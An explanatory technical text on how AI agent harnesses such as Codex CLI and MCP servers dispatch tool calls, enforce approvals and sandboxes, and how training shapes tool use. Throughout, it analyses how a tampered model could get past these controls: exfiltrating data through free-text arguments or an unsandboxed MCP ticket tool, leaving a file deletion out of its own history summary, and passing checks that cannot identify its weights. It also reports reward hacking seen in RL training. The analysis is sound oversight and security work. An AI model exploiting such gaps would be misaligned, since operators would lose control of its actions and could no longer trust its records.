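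A calendar experiment in *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) shows how often valid tool calls can be wrong. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 meeting requests into tool calls. Every call was valid both when the prompt only asked for JSON and when the engine enforced the schema, but the share of correct calls fell from 91.5% to 48% with enforcement. Almost all the errors were wrong durations. In one case, the user wanted a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the call had the right date, time, attendee and topic but a duration of 180 minutes.

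This result comes from one small model on one task, and it is hard to attribute to the masking rule alone. If the unconstrained calls were already valid, a mask that followed the schema exactly would have had almost nothing to remove. The cause may be a difference in the set-up, such as a grammar that was stricter than the schema about spacing or field order. Either way, a calendar would accept the 180-minute meeting.

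### How many calls a schema permits

The weather schema with three cities and two units permits $3 \times 2 = 6$ calls, ignoring spacing and field order. Making the unit optional raises the total to $3 \times 3 = 9$, since the model can then leave the unit out. In general, if the arguments are independent and argument $i$ has $n_i$ permitted values, the total is the product of the $n_i$. If this is an agent's only tool and the engine fully enforces the schema, the worst a tampered model can do with a single call is look up the wrong city or use the wrong unit.

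Free text removes this limit. The weather tool in vLLM's documentation accepts any string as the location, and Dong and colleagues note that nearly every token is valid inside a JSON string. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 20-token string has about $128{,}000^{20}$, or $10^{102}$, possible token sequences, though some spell the same text. Most would make the weather lookup fail. But if the function sends the location to an outside service, a tampered model could use that argument to send out a password or anything else in its prompt.

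A tool that runs shell commands can have an even simpler schema:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"command": {"type": "string"}},
 "required": ["command"]}
```

Here the mask ensures that the command arrives as a properly quoted string. A command that lists a directory's files and one that deletes them are both strings, and so is almost any program short enough to fit in the output. The schema therefore does not protect against a harmful command, even if the engine enforces it perfectly.

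The number of permitted calls only roughly indicates the possible harm. A tool whose single argument must be `keep` or `delete` permits just two calls, but `delete` may be irreversible. Developers can still reduce the danger by replacing free text with lists and ranges, or by offering several narrow tools instead of a shell. A maximum of 60 minutes would have blocked the 180-minute meeting, though not a 60-minute one. These restrictions also make tools less flexible. A coding agent needs to run commands that its developer didn't anticipate, and a weather tool limited to three other cities can't help someone in New Orleans.

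The mask applies the same limits to the original weights $\theta$ and the altered weights $\theta'$, so an operator can't tell the two installations apart by checking whether their calls are valid. If the user asks for Boston in celsius, the correct call and the altered model's call for San Francisco in fahrenheit both pass.

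## How a harness runs a tool call

A parsed tool call does nothing until the harness acts on it. OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex CLI, the terminal version of its coding agent. Bolin's January 2026 post traces one request through that code. The user types "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md" (the README is the file that introduces a software project).

### One turn of Codex

Codex first assembles a request with three main fields. The `instructions` field holds standing guidance for the agent, from a file named in the user's configuration or, if none is named, from text that ships with Codex for the chosen model. The `tools` field lists the tool schemas. Bolin's example has a shell tool that runs commands, a tool for updating the agent's written plan, a web search tool that OpenAI provides, and a weather forecast tool from an outside server. All but the web search tool have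 `strict` set to false, so the request doesn't require OpenAI's server to enforce their schemas during generation.

The `input` field is a list of messages. Codex puts several of its own ahead of the user's. One describes the sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach, and gives the rules for when the model should ask for permission. Another gives the working directory and the type of shell. Codex also adds any custom instructions from the user's configuration and files. The user's request for a diagram comes last.

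The reply in Bolin's example contains some reasoning and this call:

```json
{"type": "function_call",
 "name": "shell",
 "arguments": "{\"command\":\"cat README.md\",\"workdir\":\"/Users/mbolin/code/codex5\"}",
 "call_id": "call_8675309..."}
```

The command `cat` prints a file. Codex runs it in the given directory, then appends both the call and the following result to the input:

```json
{"type": "function_call_output",
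 "call_id": "call_8675309...",
 "output": "<p align=\"center\"><code>npm i -g @openai/codex</code>..."}
```

The shared `call_id` links the result to the call. Codex sends the longer list back to the server, and the model generates again. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, in this case with "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture." Codex then shows the reply to the user and ends the turn, whether or not the README now has a diagram in it.

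The reasoning goes back to the server as well, but Codex can read only a summary of it. The rest is encrypted, and OpenAI's servers hold the key. A harness built to compare a call with the reasoning behind it could use only the summary.

Resending everything is expensive. If each round adds $k$ tokens, then after $n$ rounds the harness has sent

$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. With 1,000 new tokens per round, a hundred rounds come to about 5 million tokens, although only 100,000 of them were new. The server avoids most of the repeated computation by caching its work on any opening stretch of the prompt that hasn't changed. To benefit from this, Codex tries not to edit earlier messages. If the user changes the sandbox settings halfway through, Codex adds a new message about the change and leaves the old one where it is.

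### From a name to a running function

Before it can run `cat`, Codex has to find the code that belongs to the name `shell`. Programmers call this step dispatch. A copy of the Codex repository preserves a commit note, *chore: refactor tool handling*, that explains how OpenAI organised it. Every tool has a specification, which goes to the model, and a handler, which is the function that does the work. A registry stores the two together. For the README call, the steps are roughly these:

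1. A router recognises the item in the model's response as a tool call.
2. The registry looks up the handler for `shell`.
3. The handler decodes the `arguments` string into a command, a directory and any time limit.
4. Codex applies its permission rules and starts the command.
5. Codex packages the output, or an error message, under the original call ID.

Shell commands, ordinary functions and tools from outside servers all take this route, with the same logging and error handling.

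The harness finds arguments of the wrong type when it decodes them. Bolin's schema describes `command` as an array, but his example call supplies a string. Although he probably simplified the example for readers, a handler that strictly followed the schema would have to convert the string or return an error.

A harness can also change the list of tools before the model receives it. Hermes Agent, a harness made by Nous Research, leaves out tools that fail an availability check. It also removes mentions of them from the remaining tools' descriptions, because models otherwise try to call the missing tools. Codex can add tools during a conversation, so the list at the start may not include every tool the model can call later. According to the commit note *feat: search_tool migrate to bring you own tool of Responses API*, the model can call a search tool, Codex runs the search on the user's machine,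 and later calls to the tools it finds go through the normal dispatch.

*Codex Source Dive (IV)*, an independent reading of the source code, describes the tool list as a menu in front of a separate system that controls execution. The model can request a test run, but it can't choose which file system the tests touch or whether a command may leave the sandbox. This is a fair account of who sets the limits, but within them the handler takes the tool's name and arguments from the model's output, and the argument to a shell tool can be a whole program.

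### Errors and time limits

When a call fails, the harness usually turns the failure into text and lets the loop continue. Codex's source code has an error type for this named `RespondToModel`. In the code change *Simplify tool implemetations (#4160)*, when the user rejects a proposed edit to a file, the harness doesn't apply it and returns "patch rejected by user" to the model as the result of its call. The model's next output determines what the agent tries next, which might be a smaller edit or the same change by another route.

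Some commands never finish, such as one that starts a web server and waits for visitors. Codex's shell schema therefore includes a `timeout_ms` argument, which lets the model suggest a time limit for its command. The operator sets the limits for outside tools. An example configuration in OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* allows a server 20 seconds to start and 45 seconds for each call.

### Shortening a long history

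When a history is outgrowing the context window, Codex shortens it through compaction. In an early implementation, the user typed `/compact`, Codex asked the model to summarise the conversation, and the summary became the new input. Codex now automatically sends the history to a dedicated address on OpenAI's server and gets back a shorter list, which includes an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's "latent understanding" of what came before.

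A user could read the old summaries, but the model had written them about its own actions. If a tampered model deleted a file and left the deletion out of its summary, later prompts would contain no record of it. With the encrypted version, the user can't check what the compaction kept. A dependable history of the agent's actions requires a log that the harness writes separately.

### Tools from outside servers

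Harness developers can't write a handler for every database, calendar and ticket system. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications to such systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Any service can use this shared protocol to offer tools to any harness. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year.

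An MCP server is a program that offers tools. It may run on the user's machine, like a server for reading local files, or on a company's computers. The harness opens a separate connection to each server. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the harness sends a `tools/list` request and receives the names, descriptions and schemas of a calculator and a weather tool. It combines these with the tools from its other servers and gives the model the full list. If the model then calls `weather_current` for San Francisco in imperial units, the harness looks up which server offered that tool and sends it a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the two arguments.

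The server replies that it is 68°F and partly cloudy, and the harness adds this text to the conversation. All communication with the server goes through the harness.

Two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. The Model Context Protocol specification's *Tools* (2026) recommends that harnesses add a prefix to tell them apart. Codex does this, which is why the forecast tool in Bolin's list is named `mcp__weather__get-forecast`. Server names can also clash, and version 0.170.0 of Codex, which Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates to 18 November 2026, added support for servers with the same name in different environments.

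The specification separates errors that a model can probably fix from those it probably can't. For example, a flight tool that receives a date in the past should return an ordinary result, marked as an error, that explains the problem and gives today's date. Harnesses should pass this result to the model so it can try again. A call to a tool that doesn't exist produces a protocol error, which a harness may pass to the model but doesn't have to.

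In the version of MCP announced in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a harness no longer opens a session with a server, and every request contains all the information needed to process it. For servers on the web, the tool's name is also sent in a header outside the main message, so a company can block particular tools at a gateway between its agents and their servers without parsing each message. Under the specification, servers should now also list their tools in a consistent order. Codex's first version of MCP support listed tools in varying orders and so kept losing the benefit of the prompt cache.

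Without sessions, a server needs another way to connect related calls. In the specification's example, a shop's server creates a basket and returns the ID `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model must copy into each later call. The ID is a string in the model's output, so the model could write a different one. The specification therefore advises servers that have user accounts to check on every call whether the caller may use that basket.

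### Where a harness can refuse a call

Codex has several ways to stop a call or limit what it does. They examine different things.

| Control | Example from Codex | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | The model may use only one tool from a browser server | The tool's name |
| Command rule | `gh pr view` runs without approval | The first words of the command |
| Hook | The user's own script checks each shell command before it runs | Whatever the script's author chose to check |
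| Approval | A person must agree before a command uses the network | The proposed action and the boundary it would cross |
| File sandbox | Commands can write only in the project's folder and temporary folders | The location and the operation |
| Network rule | Codex blocks all requests to pastebin.com | The destination |
| Limited credential | Codex's cloud version removes secrets before the agent starts work | The permissions attached to the key or account |

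An allowlist is the simplest control, because the harness never offers the excluded tools. In OpenAI's example for a server that controls a browser, the operator allows `open` and `screenshot`, and a second list removes `screenshot`. Operators can also decide which of the remaining tools need approval. Zeng's April 2026 update to *Configuration*, a file in the Codex repository, added a default approval setting for each server, which a setting for an individual tool overrides.

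Rules for shell commands are harder to write well. OpenAI (2026) published some of the rules that its own engineers use. One lets any command that starts with `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` or `kubectl logs` run outside the sandbox without approval. These commands inspect a cluster of servers, and the rule's stated purpose is debugging. But it also allows `kubectl get secrets`, which can print the cluster's stored passwords, unless another rule or the account's own permissions block it. Hooks, which OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes, are more flexible because the user's script can apply any test to a command, but someone still has to anticipate what to test for.

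Codex's settings determine how often it asks for approval. For folders under version control, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends a preset that lets Codex read files, edit them and run commands inside the project without asking. With this preset, Codex still asks before editing files outside the project or using the network. Under a stricter setting, it asks before doing anything except running read-only commands known to be safe. An option nicknamed `--yolo` turns off both approvals and the sandbox, and OpenAI advises against using it.

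Codex always requests approval before calling an outside tool whose annotations describe it as destructive. The tool's server supplies those annotations. Under the MCP specification, harnesses are to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and a delete function that the server hasn't labeled wouldn't trigger Codex's rule. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that harnesses show the user a call's arguments before sending them, but a harness can follow the protocol without doing either.

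People tire of approving actions, and Codex can send the requests to a reviewing agent instead. OpenAI uses this option internally. The reviewer checks for signs of data theft, attempts to find credentials, weakened security and destructive actions. If it fails or times out, the action doesn't run. The reviewer considers only actions that would have needed approval anyway, so actions that stay inside the sandbox run without review. Because the reviewer is also a model, its verdicts depend on its own weights.

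The operating system enforces Codex's sandbox, so the limits don't depend on anyone's judgement about a command. OpenAI says they also cover the programs that Codex's commands launch, such as package managers and test runners. This matters because a harmless-looking command to run a project's tests can execute any code the tests contain. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025), on Simon Willison's website, found that Codex restricted file access on Linux with a feature called Landlock. Since version 0.115, Codex has used a tool called bubblewrap there instead. On a Mac, it uses Apple's Seatbelt.

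Some folders stay read-only even inside a project that Codex may edit. One of them is `.codex`, which can contain hooks and configuration, so a command that could write there might loosen the checks on later commands.

Codex turns off network access for local commands by default. Turning it on gives commands unrestricted access unless the operator also enables a proxy that enforces a list of permitted domains. OpenAI's engineers use such a list, and Codex prompts them about any domain that isn't on it. The proxy is also meant to block public-looking domain names that lead to private machines. OpenAI says this check reduces the risk without eliminating it, and recommends adding controls at a lower level of the network for anyone who expects that kind of attack.

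Credentials limit what an agent can do even if every other check lets a call through. An agent with a key that can only read a database can't delete a record with that key, whatever SQL it writes. Codex's cloud version provides secrets while it installs a project's dependencies, then removes them before the model starts working. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, ChatGPT Wallet similarly gives an agent a substitute payment credential and hides the real card details from it. The user reviews the merchant, the items and the total, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan.

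### What Codex's sandbox leaves out

The sandbox covers the commands that Codex runs through its own shell tool. Bolin writes that Codex doesn't sandbox other tools, such as those from MCP servers, and that these tools "are responsible for enforcing their own guardrails."

Suppose the network is off and the model calls the shell tool with a command that uploads the README to a website. The operating system blocks the connection. But if the user has connected an MCP server for a ticket system, the model could call the server's tool for creating a ticket and put the README's contents in the description. The server is a separate program with its own network connection, so Codex's network setting doesn't affect it. Codex's allowlist could exclude the tool, and its approval rules could stop the call, but the sandbox wouldn't. According to OpenAI's documentation from later in the year, calls to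 such tools still rely on approvals.

The MCP specification requires servers to validate their inputs, control access and limit how often clients can call them. Since July, a server can also respond to a call by requesting confirmation from the user. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this before running a query that would delete data. But a server that checks the length of a ticket's description and the user's right to create tickets would still accept a README as the description, because it is valid text.

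### A harness in about a hundred lines

A harness can work without much of Codex's machinery. *mini-swe-agent* is a deliberately small harness from the team that makes SWE-bench, a set of real software problems for testing coding agents. The class that contains its agent loop is about 100 lines of Python, and a little more code connects it to a model and a machine. Its only tool is the bash shell.

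*Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) goes through the code of an early version of the harness, which doesn't use the model's function-calling interface. The harness sends the task to the model, searches the reply for a shell command, runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. If the reply isn't in the right format, or the command takes too long, the model gets a message about the problem and can try again. Each command runs through `subprocess.run`, a standard Python function that starts a program and waits for it to finish. Because every command gets a new process, a change of directory doesn't carry over to the next command. The conversation history keeps growing, with no compaction.

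The project's developers report that Gemini 3 Pro, using mini-swe-agent, solved 74% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark. SWE-bench also has a leaderboard on which every model uses mini-swe-agent, because differences between harnesses would otherwise make the models hard to compare.

An agent can do substantial work with a harness that builds a prompt, finds a command in the reply, runs it, returns the output and has a rule for when to stop. A registry, MCP connections and compaction make it practical to offer more tools and take on longer tasks. Approvals and sandboxes restrict what the model's output can do, but the loop runs without them and shows no error message if someone leaves them out.

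### Whose permissions a call uses

When `subprocess.run` starts a command, the command normally runs under the harness's user account. If that account can read a folder of private keys, so can the command. Codex's sandbox removes some of these permissions, but any command the model writes can use the rest. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* likewise states that agent-generated code can use the files, credentials and network connections of the environment it runs in.

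None of these steps checks the model's weights. A command rule compares strings, and a sandbox checks paths and destinations. An MCP request identifies the application that sent it (for example, `my-app` version 1.0), but the protocol's standard fields don't identify the model. Codex's optional logs record the model at the start of a conversation, presumably by name, but a name can stay the same when someone replaces the weights. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* points out that the model can even be an open one running on the user's own machine.

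Codex runs `cat README.md` with the same handler, rules and permissions whether the original weights $\theta$ or the altered weights $\theta'$ produced it. If $\theta'$ instead produces a command that replaces the README with an empty file, Codex's recommended preset also allows it without asking the user, because the file is inside the project.

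## How training teaches a model to call tools

A harness can run only the calls that a model writes, and a model trained on ordinary text is unlikely to write `get_current_temperature` when someone asks for the temperature in Paris. Developers can describe the convention for calls in the prompt, or they can train the model to use it without being shown. In their survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) observe that developers increasingly train tool use into the model's weights.

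### Early practice: a convention in the prompt

In 2022, models learned to call tools mainly from examples in the prompt. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without changing its weights. For questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, the prompt contained six hand-written examples, each made up of thoughts, actions and observations. One example looks up the elevation of an area in the western United States with actions such as `Search[Colorado orogeny]` and `Lookup[eastern sector]`, and ends with `Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]`. PaLM imitated the pattern on new questions, and a simple Wikipedia interface returned the text for each observation.

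In a text-based game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt completed 71% of tasks. An earlier agent, trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of task, completed 37%. But on the Wikipedia questions, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning without any tools (27.4% against 29.4%). *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed ReAct's success in the game to how closely the prompt's examples resembled the test tasks. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could worsen the results.

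Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022), in *MRKL Systems*, compared prompting with prompt tuning, a light form of training that freezes the model's weights and trains only a short series of extra numbers that the software places before the prompt. In their design, a language model sends each question to a suitable module, such as a calculator, and must extract the numbers and the operation from the sentence. Both the prompted version, which had ten examples in its prompt, and the tuned version got every addition right when the question used digits. When the question spelled out nine-digit numbers in words, the prompted version scored 0% and the tuned version 98%. The calculator did the arithmetic, so every error came from passing it the wrong input.

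Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 runs that had reached correct answers. ReAct had been the worst of four prompting methods with these models on the Wikipedia questions, and fine-tuning made it the best of the four. The fine-tuned models were given only the question, without the six examples, because they had learned the pattern in their weights.

### Toolformer

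Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a model produce its own training examples. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-J receives a few example calls and a passage of web text. The software finds places where GPT-J gives a high enough probability to the marker that opens a call, and samples several calls at each.
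2. The software runs every call and records the result.
3. A filter keeps a call only if the call and its result make the following text easier for GPT-J to predict.
4. The software inserts the surviving calls and results into the original text, and the researchers fine-tune GPT-J on it.

The filter uses the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a call at position $i$, let $z$ be some extra text placed in front. The loss on the tokens from position $i$ onwards is

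$$L_i(z) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i}\,\log p_\theta(x_j \mid z, x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}).$$

The factors $w_0, w_1, \dots$ are $\tfrac{5}{15}, \tfrac{4}{15}, \tfrac{3}{15}, \tfrac{2}{15}, \tfrac{1}{15}$ and then zero, so only the next five tokens count, and the nearest counts most. The filter compares two quantities:

$$L_i^{+} = L_i(\text{call and result}), \qquad L_i^{-} = \min\{L_i(\text{nothing}),\ L_i(\text{call without result})\}.$$

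It keeps the call if $L_i^{-} - L_i^{+} \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is a margin that the researchers set for each tool.

Take the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", with the call `Calculator(400 / 1400)` and its result, 0.29, placed before "29". Suppose for illustration that "29" is one token. GPT-J gives it probability 0.01 with no call, 0.02 with the call alone and 0.8 with the call and result, and the later tokens don't change. Then

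$$L_i^{-} - L_i^{+} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\log 0.8 - \log 0.02\right) = \tfrac{1}{3}\log 40 \approx 1.23.$$

The call passes with a margin of 1 but fails with 2. The comparison uses 0.02 instead of 0.01, so the result is not credited with information the call alone provided.

Among the real examples, a question about the length of the Nile, placed just before "6,853 kilometers", scored 2.08. A pointless division of 85 patients by 23, where 23 was a percentage, scored −0.02. But the filter made mistakes. A search for "Fast train success", prompted by a slogan on a web page, returned an article about a hit single and scored 0.92, more than a correct translation of a Portuguese heading. A stricter margin removes more of these mistakes but leaves fewer examples. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 cut the calculator examples from 3,680 to 138.

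After fine-tuning, the surrounding software let the model write until it produced an arrow, which marks where a result goes. The software then ran the tool, inserted the result and let the model continue. The test prompts contained no example calls. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of the tests.

| Model | Facts (T-REx) | Maths problems (ASDiv) | General questions (WebQS) |
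|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 31.9 | 7.5 | 18.5 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on similar text without calls | 33.2 | 9.6 | 18.4 |
| Toolformer with calls blocked | 34.9 | 14.8 | 18.9 |
| Toolformer | 53.5 | 40.4 | 26.3 |
| GPT-3, about 25 times larger | 39.8 | 14.0 | 29.0 |

The researchers blocked calls by setting the probability of the opening marker to zero, as a mask does in constrained decoding. Most of Toolformer's advantage then disappeared, so that part came from the calls rather than the extra training text.

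Toolformer's weights determined how the marker that opens a tool call ranked among possible next tokens, and the decoding code determined how high it had to rank for a call to start. In these tests, the code started a call whenever the marker was among the ten most probable tokens, and the model called a tool on 98.1% of the T-REx questions and all of the WebQS questions. When the marker had to be the most probable token, the figures fell to 40.3% and 8.5%. Even under this stricter rule, the calls raised accuracy on T-REx from 34.9% to 47.8%, and the model tended to make them on questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

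Schick and colleagues also found that models with fewer than about 775 million parameters gained little from any tool except the Wikipedia search. Toolformer couldn't use one tool's result as the input to another, because the procedure generated each training call separately.

### Fine-tuning on tool conversations

Developers teach longer sequences of calls by fine-tuning models on complete conversations that contain many calls and results. In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected such conversations by running a large Qwen model on 1,638 real software problems in a coding harness called Pi. They kept the 504 runs in which the final edit fixed the failing tests without breaking any others. These conversations averaged 104 messages, 51 of them written by the model.

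The model's task in fine-tuning is to predict each token of the conversation from the tokens before it, but developers usually count only some of the predictions. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where the loss mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that a model generated and 0 for all others. In Hugging Face's Paris example, the mask is 0 for the schema and the question, 1 for the call, 0 for the result of 22, and 1 for the final sentence. The result still affects training, because it is part of the context from which the model learns to write "22°C" in its answer. But training doesn't push the model to predict the 22.

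The harness supplies the tool's result whenever the model is in use, so the model does not need to predict it. Including the result in the training loss would train the model to guess temperatures and the contents of files. It could also teach the model to continue past its own call and invent a result.

Masking isn't essential, though. Yao and colleagues trained their smaller models on observations as well as thoughts and actions, and Toolformer's standard training objective appears to have included the tools' results too. Both methods worked. Xu and colleagues explain the masking rule but don't report an experiment without it.

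### Reinforcement learning inside a harness

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate recorded calls. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, a program scores each complete run, and training makes the outputs from better runs more likely. For coding agents, the score is usually 1 if the edited software passes a set of tests and 0 if it doesn't.

A common method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several runs at the same task. If run $i$ has score $r_i$, its advantage is

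$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \varepsilon},$$

where $\text{std}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If 4 runs out of 16 succeed, the mean is 0.25, each success has an advantage of about 1.7, and each failure has about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the scores teach the model nothing.

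For each token $a_t$ that the model generated after context $s_t$, training compares the token's probability under the new weights with its probability under the weights that produced the run. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, write the main part of the objective as

$$\min\{\rho_t A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\delta, 1+\delta)\,A_i\}, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

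A positive advantage favours raising the token's probability, and a negative one favours lowering it. The clip limits the change. If $\delta = 0.2$, once the probability of a token from a successful run has risen by 20%, raising it further doesn't increase the objective. Another term penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference version.

The context $s_t$ includes tool results, but only the model's own tokens count as actions. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states this rule. A successful run may include a command that printed a long file. The model chose the command but not the file's contents.

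Every call in a run gets the same advantage, so a successful run makes even its useless calls more probable. Over many runs, the calls that appear more often in successes than in failures gain the most probability.

Training also reinforces calls that raise the score by cheating. When Xu and colleagues split each run into separate training examples and gave each one the whole run's score, they saw significant reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task properly. Du and colleagues found agents taking shortcuts that exposed grading information, so they hid the software's version history during each run and restricted network access.

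### Training through unmodified harnesses

Reinforcement learning systems used to require developers to rewrite an agent to fit the training software. Polar avoids this by placing a proxy between the harness and the server that runs the model. The harness keeps the same prompts, tools and loop, and only the server address in its settings changes. The method works even if the trainers don't have the harness's source code.

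When the harness sends a request, the proxy translates it for the local server, records the exact tokens and their probabilities, and returns the reply in the format the harness expects. The proxy records the tokens because a harness receives parsed calls and may rewrite them when it adds them to the history. Converting the rewritten text back into tokens could give a different sequence from the one the model generated. If compaction replaces the history, Polar starts a new training sequence.

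Xu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model separately through each of four harnesses, using 293 tasks. They then tested each version on SWE-bench Verified in the harness used to train it. Du and colleagues used a similar proxy to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model through three unmodified harnesses.

| Experiment | Harness | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
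| Xu and colleagues | Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Du and colleagues | OpenCode | 57.2% | 66.6% | 9.4 |
| Du and colleagues | OpenHands SDK | 64.0% | 70.4% | 6.4 |
| Du and colleagues | Claude Code | 62.4% | 68.2% | 5.8 |

The benchmark has 500 problems, so after training the model solved 3 more with Qwen Code and 113 more with Codex. Xu and colleagues report no margin of error, and a gain of 3 could easily be chance. They attribute the large gain to Codex's unfamiliar tools, its handling of context and its way of submitting an edit. This seems right, because even after training, the model solved fewer problems in Codex than the untrained model did in any of the other three harnesses. The model probably learned more about working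 in Codex than about programming.

Le and colleagues found much smaller effects. They took an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had already fine-tuned on tool use and trained it further on recorded runs from four harnesses. Two versions of this training raised the average solve rate by 0.48 and 0.77 points, and the uncertainty range for the larger gain included zero. In a fifth harness that they left out of the training, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points. In the same harness, the fine-tuned model and one of the further-trained versions searched, edited and ran tests about equally often.

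Several differences in the set-up could explain this. Le and colleagues mostly replayed a fixed set of old runs, while Polar kept collecting new ones from the model as it changed. Their model also solved only about 6% of the problems, and it had already learned to use tools before the reinforcement learning began. Counts of action types would also miss changes in the arguments, such as editing the right file instead of the wrong one. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that every round of training greatly changes an agent's calls.

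What a model learns can also depend on the harness it trained with. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues in which agents trained with a minimal harness performed much worse when their tools changed.

Training commonly keeps the harness fixed, but it doesn't have to. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trains models for Codex, and argues that such training has to treat the harness as fixed. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), however, describes a method that revises the agent's tools and hooks while training the weights, so an improvement could come from the revisions or the weights. In the Polar and LEGO-RL experiments, the harness stayed the same, so the gains came from the weights.

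### New calls from the same harness

If the model in Codex solved 113 more problems after training, it must have made different tool calls, and Codex ran them with its existing parser and handlers.

The same would be true of training with a harmful aim. Neither the fine-tuning loss nor the GRPO objective contains a term for what a call does to the user. Fine-tuning makes the calls in its examples more probable, and reinforcement learning does the same for the calls in high-scoring runs. Either method can therefore make a model more likely to write a command that deletes files, without any change to the harness.

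Ordinary training also makes calls depend on conditions that no one programmed. When Schick and colleagues tested Toolformer on questions in six languages, it called the translator for 63.8% to 94.9% of the questions in five of the languages, but for 7.3% of those in Hindi. The software applied the same rule to every language, so the difference came from how the weights responded to the text.

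## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

Training can change an agent's calls without changing its harness. Other experiments keep the weights and change the harness. They compare $S(\theta,h_1)$ with $S(\theta,h_2)$, where $S(\theta,h)$ is the average score of weights $\theta$ in harness $h$ on a set of tasks. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent, a coding harness, with the first empirical demonstration that redesigning the interface can substantially raise a model's score. In comparisons from 2026, the difference in score between harnesses ranges from almost zero to more than 20 points.

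### Large differences

In *PolyWorkBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in four harnesses on 67 office tasks, such as turning Japanese receipts into an English spreadsheet. They ran each pairing of model and harness three times, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Scripts scored the files the agent produced from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Hermes | Codex | Spread |
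|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.923 | 0.778 | 0.805 | 0.698 | 0.225 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.797 | 0.709 | 0.800 | 0.612 | 0.188 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.793 | 0.673 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.120 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.823 | 0.887 | 0.064 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.815 | 0.794 | 0.837 | 0.808 | 0.043 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.781 | 0.009 |

Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first of the eight models in Claude Code and sixth in Codex. Its score fell much more on the ten tasks with English instructions (from 0.915 to 0.601) than on the six with Chinese instructions (from 0.972 to 0.929).

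These scores are less certain than three decimal places suggest. Each is the best of three runs, and Li and colleagues give no margins of error. They also report a second measure, which takes the best of three results for each task. On that measure, the gap between Claude Code and Codex for Claude Opus 4.8 shrinks to 0.141, so the model could do some of the tasks in Codex, but not reliably. GPT-5.5 gets its lowest score in OpenClaw on the main measure, but its highest there on the second. The tiny spread for GLM-5.1 is also hard to trust, because the paper gives two values, 0.801 and 0.777, for the same score of another model.

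In *Finding the Right Fit*, a different team, Li and colleagues, paired five models with four harnesses on three sets of tasks, counting one run per task. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the OpenHands harness and 19 in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in Pi. Claude therefore led by 5 tasks in OpenHands and trailed by 19 in Pi. Each score has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the 5-task lead could be chance, but chance is a much less plausible explanation for the 24-task swing between harnesses.

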